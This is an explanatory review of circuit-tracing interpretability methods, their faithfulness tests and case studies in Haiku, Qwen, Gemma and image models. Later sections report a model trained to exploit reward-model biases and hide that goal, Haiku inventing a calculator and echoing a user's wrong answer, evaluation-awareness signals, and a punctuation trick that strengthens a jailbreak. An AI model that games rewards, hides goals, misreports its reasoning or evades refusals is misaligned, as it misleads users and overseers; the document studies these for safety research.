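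It is reasonable to change features in groups, because similar features share a role and changing only one may do little. It is also reasonable to choose the range of layers for each experiment, because no single range captures everything a cross-layer feature does. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse, since a graph makes far more detailed predictions than these experiments test. A useful control would be to reverse a random group of equally active features over the same layers and check that the predicted effect does not appear.

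Strengthening an intervention is less useful for confirming predictions of no effect. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and its graph has one path from the name and another from "plays" and "sport". Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" or the "sport" features had a large effect on the answer and a comparatively small effect on the other group, as expected if the two paths are parallel. Keeping attention fixed weakens even this test, because it removes one way the groups could affect each other.

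### Tests over whole graphs

Case studies test only the few connections that researchers chose to examine. For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts and ablated every feature in each graph, one at a time. A feature's total influence best predicted how much ablating it would change the output distribution, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation.

They also compared the influence between pairs of features with the change in the later feature after they ablated the earlier one. The average Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72, so the graph is fairly good at ranking how strongly one feature affects another. Because influence has no sign, they used the absolute size of each change. The correlation doesn't measure how often the graph correctly predicts whether one feature excites or inhibits another. They also patched each feature over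 a fixed range of three layers, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

A more demanding test applies the same disturbance to the original model and the local replacement model and compares how their internal states change. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, the error is at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ even if the replacement model's change has the ideal size, so most of the error at this distance comes from the difference in direction.

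The discrepancies compound over later layers, and the size of the change can be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalisation causes this, because the original model rescales a disturbed vector and the local replacement model doesn't. Per-layer transcoders had lower error one layer after the disturbance, but errors built up slightly faster over several layers in the largest ones.

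Larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLP outputs better and get higher graph scores, but the largest were slightly less faithful in these tests. A team that chooses its transcoder by replacement score could therefore end up with a less faithful one. The results also suggest that effects a few layers away are fairly predictable from a graph, while a long chain of steps needs its own experiments. The successful case studies don't contradict this, since they mostly check whether groups of features go up or down, and by roughly how much.

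### What a well-scoring graph can leave out

Completeness is an average, so the missing part may include the step that matters most. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitalization, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder's training data probably contained few texts like this. Lindsey and colleagues report that, in their own work on open models, error nodes often obscure the important circuits.

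A graph also omits inactive features, even if their inactivity explains the answer. Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets +3 from the form of a question and −5 from features for a familiar name. Its pre-activation is −2, so it's inactive and has no node, and the graph doesn't show that the name suppressed it. Without the familiar name, its pre-activation would be +3, and the model might decline to answer.

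Haiku has features of this kind. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about known people, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about invented ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active in at least one prompt from each pair. An analyst can add such features to a graph by hand but must first suspect that they matter. The researchers suggest searching automatically for inactive features that a single ablation would activate.

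An attribution graph is also limited by the choice of output, because a model can represent something that has no effect on the next word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces graphs back from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations, and compares them with ordinary graphs for the same prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the features found only in the toxicity graph reduced the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating the features found only in the ordinary graph changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8.

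The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the probe's features changed the token in 25% of cases. A concept that a probe can detect may also have no effect on what the model does. Even so, an attribution graph for a model's next word isn't a reliable way to tell whether the model recognised a toxic passage.

### Cross-layer features that skip steps

A CLT can reproduce a model perfectly and still leave out a step of its computation. *Circuit Tracing* raised this possibility with an example of Copenhagen and Denmark features, and a LessWrong post, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrates it in a network with known weights. ICML also lists a paper with the same title as the post.

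The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1. It does so in two steps:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The sum is therefore 2 when both pairs differ, and $i$ is above zero only in that case.

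The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each responded to one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. Four others covered the inputs that make it false. The CLT had learned a lookup table, while a per-layer transcoder trained on the same data kept the second step.

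The CLT has no reconstruction errors, so its graph would get perfect replacement and completeness scores. Steering might not expose the mistake either. Suppressing one of the lookup features also changes the first layer's output, which the real second layer reads, so the answer would probably change as the graph predicts. A better test is to block the second layer from reading the first layer's output. This breaks the original network, although the CLT implies that the second layer needs nothing from the first.

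The training penalty may encourage such shortcuts. It depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, so one feature with four decoder vectors of length 1 contributes $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four features with one such vector each contribute 4 in total (ignoring the tanh). The penalty is therefore smaller when one early feature writes to many layers than when each later layer has its own feature.

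The post also looks for signs of this in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in the CLT graphs came from the first two layers, but in the per-layer graphs, contributions came from all depths.

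The two kinds of graph can also suggest different explanations. Gemma-2-2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The per-layer graph contains general features for lists of present-tense verbs, alongside features for forms of "sell". The CLT graph has mostly direct connections from the earliest features, which would suggest that the model had memorised the text. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. These results are good evidence that the verb features affect the model's choice, but they don't show that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be more accurate for this prompt.

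Readers of the post raised fair objections. One pointed out that a single layer can compute the toy function, and asked whether the missing step matters if the outputs agree. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant to explain how the original network works. Another reader suggested feeding both networks inputs other than +1 and −1, where a lookup table should fail. That would give the dispute over the meaning of faithfulness a measurable test. A third had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with a penalty that counts each decoder vector separately, the remedy the researchers consider most promising. This barely changed how active features were spread over the layers, so the joined decoder vectors may not be the main cause.

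### Do transcoders learn the model's mechanism?

Per-layer transcoders can't skip layers, but they can still imitate a layer's output using a different method from the layer's own. Suppose an MLP doubles its input, and the input 3 is common in the training text. A transcoder could store the answer 6 for all inputs near 3. It would be right at 3, but its slope there would be 0 instead of 2, so its output wouldn't change when the input changed slightly, as the MLP's would.

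A preliminary note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examined this problem in a toy model and considered "Jacobian matching" as a remedy. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this method as penalising differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the original's. In the example, it would penalise the gap between 0 and 2.

The same derivatives can be used to test existing transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well these derivatives align in six transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a selection of the model's own neurons. Nearly all their alignment came from features that closely resemble single neurons, and the other features contributed only about 0.1 except in the last few layers. This strengthens the case for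 using neurons as units, at least where small changes matter, but doesn't settle which units are easier to understand.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) is more favourable to transcoders. It compared a transcoder with a sparse autoencoder on a model whose true features are known. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder. But a cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, and the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.01, so low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a transcoder has found the right features.

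The post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reproduces the main results of Gao and colleagues on three language tasks and argues that their pruning method, like transcoders, produces unfaithful circuits. It warns against judging a method only by how small its circuits are and how well they perform the task.

### A replication on a known mechanism

Researchers can also check a graph by tracing a behaviour that they have already explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025) used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

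Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, built a graph for this prompt, and then varied the starting year to see which endings each feature promoted. Some features promoted larger numbers, but they only partly resembled the known neurons. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted endings above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted small numbers, and a fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

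Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from how sparse transcoders learn to represent a computation. Combining graphs for many starting years might reveal something closer to the known mechanism. The year-comparison circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' statistical tests, so the earlier explanation is itself open to question, and the comparison isn't a clear failure for the CLT.

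The replication also shows that a label based only on example texts can be wrong about what a feature does on a particular prompt. The texts that most strongly activated the "above 60" feature had larger years following smaller ones, so an analyst would probably label it "greater than", but its measured effect on the output barely depended on the starting year. The feature that responded only to 11 in the test was active before many small numbers in ordinary text. Goodfire suggests that other features may account for the mismatch between the example texts and the measured effects, because it measured each feature's direct effect separately.

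### Questions to ask about a published graph

- What are the replacement and completeness scores after pruning, and are there large error nodes at the steps that matter most to the explanation?
- Do the intermediate steps also appear in a graph that uses a different kind of transcoder, or the model's own neurons?
- Which interventions tested an effect more than one step away?
- How many features did the researchers change at once, by what factor and over which layers, and did they try a random group for comparison?
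- Does the result hold when attention patterns are free to change?
- Which features become active if the prompt changes slightly, and could their absence explain the original answer?
- Did anyone test the labels on new texts, and would a second analyst form the same supernodes?

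## What circuit tracing has found in large models

Most of the detailed findings concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to trace a range of the model's behaviours. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their case studies come from that quarter. The four cases below are therefore evidence that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but they don't show how common those mechanisms are. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before each intervention, so they couldn't fit the labels to the results.

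### Recalling a fact in two steps

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains both a two-step route through Texas and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, and both groups promote "say Austin". The memorised link appears as direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

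Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin", left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. The researchers then replaced the middle step by suppressing the "Texas" features and activating "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". Features for places that aren't US states had to be activated more strongly to change the answer. These swaps show that later layers can turn a state feature into the name of its capital, but not how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the direct edges.

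Arora and colleagues found the same groups among the neurons of another model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the California swap also worked in Gemma-2 2B.

### Planning a rhyme

The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to features on the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promote the final word. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

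Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Changing the same features at any other token had no effect on the last word. The planned word also affects the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which helps the line end in "rabbit".

In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" features, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. But they found naturally occurring features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The CLT may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. The injections show that Haiku can write towards a planned word in many poems, but they don't show that it usually does.

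### Recognising a name

Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin it replies with an apology that it has no record of him. The graphs suggest that the model declines by default. Features for the chat format activate "can't answer" features, and features for names in general activate "unknown name" features, which also promote declining. For Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppress both groups. Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and the graphs also show how such features connect to the refusal.

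When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing those features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words like "Underspecified". But activating "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make the model decline, and most of the interesting effects required activating features far above their normal levels. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

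They also traced a hallucination they hadn't induced. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to name a paper. This fits the idea that a familiar name can switch off the model's default of declining even when it lacks the specific fact, but this is only one example.

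### Written reasoning that departs from the computation

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take this text as a record of how the model reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases. In one, Haiku has to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows it using the square root of 64, as its text suggests. In another, it needs the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly. It claims to have used a calculator, which it doesn't have, and the graph shows no sign of a real calculation.

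In the third case, the user says they worked the problem out by hand and got 4. After finding the cosine, Haiku has to multiply it by 5. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the multiplication by 5 combine to produce 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. Haiku then gives 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved its response away from 0.8.

The researchers also varied the user's suggestion. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the number the user proposed, while in the square-root problem it always reached the correct answer. This test requires only the model's text, not a graph. The graph shows how the hint produced the false intermediate step, but not why the model attended to the hint, because the method freezes attention patterns. The researchers chose these prompts with a good idea of what they would find, so the case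 doesn't show that they could detect unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use.

In a milder example, Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 + 59 describes carrying the 1, but its attribution graph shows separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum.

### Which open models plan ahead

Few outsiders can check claims about Haiku directly, because its weights are private. In August 2025, Anthropic and four other organisations published a joint review of circuit tracing, which Lindsey and colleagues wrote separately from the Haiku study. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced the review together with open-source CLTs and code for training more. Goodfire, one of the participants, concluded from its replication on GPT-2 that CLTs can find interesting structure semi-autonomously, but that different kinds of transcoder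 may break a mechanism down differently.

Hanna and Ameisen provide the most systematic follow-up to the rhyme case. They say that a model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to prepare a context that suits the word (backward planning). Being able to predict a future word from the model's activations isn't enough to show planning, because a model that always outputs the even numbers in order would pass that test without planning.

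Five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters differed in how well they chose between "a" and "an" when the right article depended on a planned word such as "accountant". All five usually got "a" right, since it is the more common article. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4B model sometimes chose "an" correctly and the 8B model did so more often, but only the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

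Features for the planned word were present even in models that did poorly. Setting these features to zero reduced the probability of a correct "an", and multiplying them by five in cases where the model had failed raised it sharply. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither intervention did much for "a", perhaps because the model prefers "a" without any planning. Freezing all the other features made the effects of "accountant" features much weaker, so most of their influence runs through intermediate steps rather than coming from pointing in the same direction as the logit for "an".

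In the couplet test, each model had to complete 985 generated first lines. The 14B model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. Its attribution graphs show a simpler method than Haiku's. Near the end of the second line, "near end of line" features make attention heads attend back to the end of the first line and bring forward the sound to rhyme with.

To test this, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original rhyme features and injected those from another couplet. The 14B model then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, then steered the model towards the new rhyme again. The model was about as likely to produce that rhyme after either line, so the rewritten line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original.

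The Haiku result may therefore not extend to models of this size. The two studies also used different transcoders and tests, which could explain part of the gap. Hanna and Ameisen did find features in some 8B and 14B graphs that prepare a short phrase such as "in the night", which suggests that planning over a few words appears in smaller models than planning over a whole line.

### Images as input and output

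*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the method to Gemma-3-4B, which accepts images and text. Features that combine what something looks like with what it means appear only from around layer 20 of 34. In one experiment, when the researchers suppressed features for the appearance of Mars and activated features for Earth, the model's later features and its answer changed to Earth.

The researchers also traced a common error, in which a model shown a hand with six fingers outputs "five". Features for "hand" strongly activate "five", while visual features for the digit 6 remain weak. The model has features for counting what is in an image, but the usual association between hands and five appears to override them. The researchers ran all of these interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so the results test this replacement model more directly than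 the original. They judged the effects by inspection. Labelling features is also slow, since computing example activations for one graph of about 1,000 features took 20 hours on an H100 chip.

*DifFRACT* traces circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text by starting with noise and refining it in four steps. Each graph explains why one feature is active at one step, not how the model produces the whole image. On average over 20 prompts, text supplied 90% of the influence in the graphs at the first step and 5% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of the images, while suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none.

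The same study has an unusually good control. Image generators tend to give familiar objects their usual colour, so a request for a white stop sign often produces a red one. The researchers suppressed a "red" feature together with three companion features, and varied only how they chose the companions. An annotator who didn't know the condition judged 240 images for each:

| Choice of companion features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
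|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| None ("red" feature only) | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the words of the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most often active together with "red" | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Picked from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over the simple co-activation rule was not statistically significant for colour, but interventions chosen with the graph destroyed the object less often. They failed on a blue strawberry, where suppressing the features associated with red destroyed the object every time. The graphs are also far from complete. For features of the image, other features supplied only 46% of the input that the pruned graphs were meant to explain, and error nodes supplied 30%.

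### When features trace out a curve

The joint review's criticism that transcoders "shatter" geometric structure applies most clearly to quantities such as length or position. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to track how many characters each token adds.

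Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku represents the running count as a position on a curve in a few dimensions of its activations. Each sparse feature is active for a certain range of counts, which corresponds to a stretch of the curve, and these stretches overlap. The researchers compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Attention heads then "twist" the curve so that the model can compare the count with the width of the line.

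A simplified version shows why a rotation is useful. A count of $n$ characters lies on a circle at an angle of $2n$ degrees, and so does a line width of $n$ characters. A width of 75 is therefore at 150°. If a head rotates the count by 10° before taking the dot product, the best match comes at a count of 70, because 140° + 10° = 150°. The head therefore gives its highest score when five characters remain. Nearby counts score almost as high, with a count of 75 still scoring cos 10° ≈ 0.98, so determining the remaining space precisely would take several such comparisons.

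A graph of individual features would show this rotation as many edges between count features and width features. Even if every edge were correct, a reader might miss that one operation produces them all. The line-break study still looks for a mechanism that runs through particular heads and layers, but it no longer treats each feature as a separate concept.

An informal follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, compared several open models on the line-break task and found that size alone doesn't determine how well they do. It also found position features whose automatic labels were wrong.

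### Reading words instead of edges

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) moves further from circuits. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

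Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The average runs over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$. An attribution graph also uses Jacobians, but only for one prompt and with attention and MLP outputs held fixed. Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. If a direction raises the logit of "Texas" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, the average is zero and the direction does not appear in the lens. A direction that raises the logit in most contexts still appears.

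In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. The model wrote only the count, but the lens also showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" in the middle layers. When the researchers suppressed the directions the lens picks out, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it hadn't written down.

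The researchers compare these directions to the global workspace, a proposed mechanism by which the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey during the study, which changed partly in response, so their commentary is informed but not a separate test.

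Like circuit tracing, the lens uses the residual stream, linear effects on the output and interventions. It doesn't use a transcoder, so it needs no second network, but without an attribution graph it doesn't show how one concept leads to the next. It covers mainly concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

### Use in audits

Lindsey and colleagues also applied circuit tracing to a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models and to hide this goal. Reward models score a model's responses during training, and one of their biases was a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself.

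A feature for these biases was active on all 100 short prompts in chat format, but on only one of the same 100 texts without it. Training seems to have tied the goal to the model's role as an assistant. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. When answering a question about law schools, the model told users to call the emergency number 42% of the time and to vote 56% of the time. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

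These effects are large, but the researchers already knew what goal to look for, so the experiment explained the problem without testing whether an auditor would have discovered it.

Another analysis did suggest a new weakness. Haiku had started to answer a disguised harmful request and refused only at the start of its second sentence. The graph connected the refusal to "new sentence" features. The researchers then told the model not to use punctuation, and the attack became somewhat more effective. Even here, the graph left out attention patterns that were much of the mechanism.

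In some safety evaluations, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was behaving well. Removing those representations sometimes led to malicious behaviour, so an evaluator who saw only the original responses could have judged the model safer than it was. This kind of audit requires a way to find and remove the relevant directions, but not an attribution graph.

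Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on attribution graphs for safety. They write that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe, because the method could easily have missed one.

A probe takes less compute than an attribution graph and can run on every response. Lindsey and colleagues accept that probes may be enough once someone has a hypothesis, but argue that graphs help earlier, when nobody knows what to look for. Among these studies, the image experiment comes closest to directly comparing graphs with a simpler method, and the simple rule did nearly as well as the graphs on the main outcome.

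### How much of a model to explain

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes the field's aim as a comprehensive account of the computations in a neural network. The argument for this aim is that people can't test for mechanisms they haven't thought of. In the rhyme example, Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, but they found a plan on the line break. They expect such surprises to become more common as models improve. Their claim that they learned things from the graphs that they wouldn't have guessed is subjective, because they didn't record their predictions in advance. They also say that when a graph works, a trained reader can often spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two.

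In late 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued for a different approach, which they call pragmatic interpretability. They start from a concrete safety problem, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first. On this view, reverse engineering is worthwhile only where prompting, probing or steering is not enough. Researchers who set out to reverse engineer models risk spending years improving transcoders without knowing whether better reconstruction makes any model safer.

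The pragmatic approach has a weakness too, because its measurable tasks have to come from problems that someone has already identified. A model might pass every task and still have a harmful mechanism that no one thought to test for. Attribution graphs don't yet solve this problem either.

The two sides disagree less about methods than about whether researchers can guess the most dangerous mechanisms. If they can, simple tests of each guess will usually be a better use of effort, but if they can't, someone needs a tool for finding those mechanisms, even one that takes a lot of work to use. One could test this by giving two teams the same model with a behaviour unknown to both, letting only one team use attribution graphs, and comparing how long each takes to find the behaviour.
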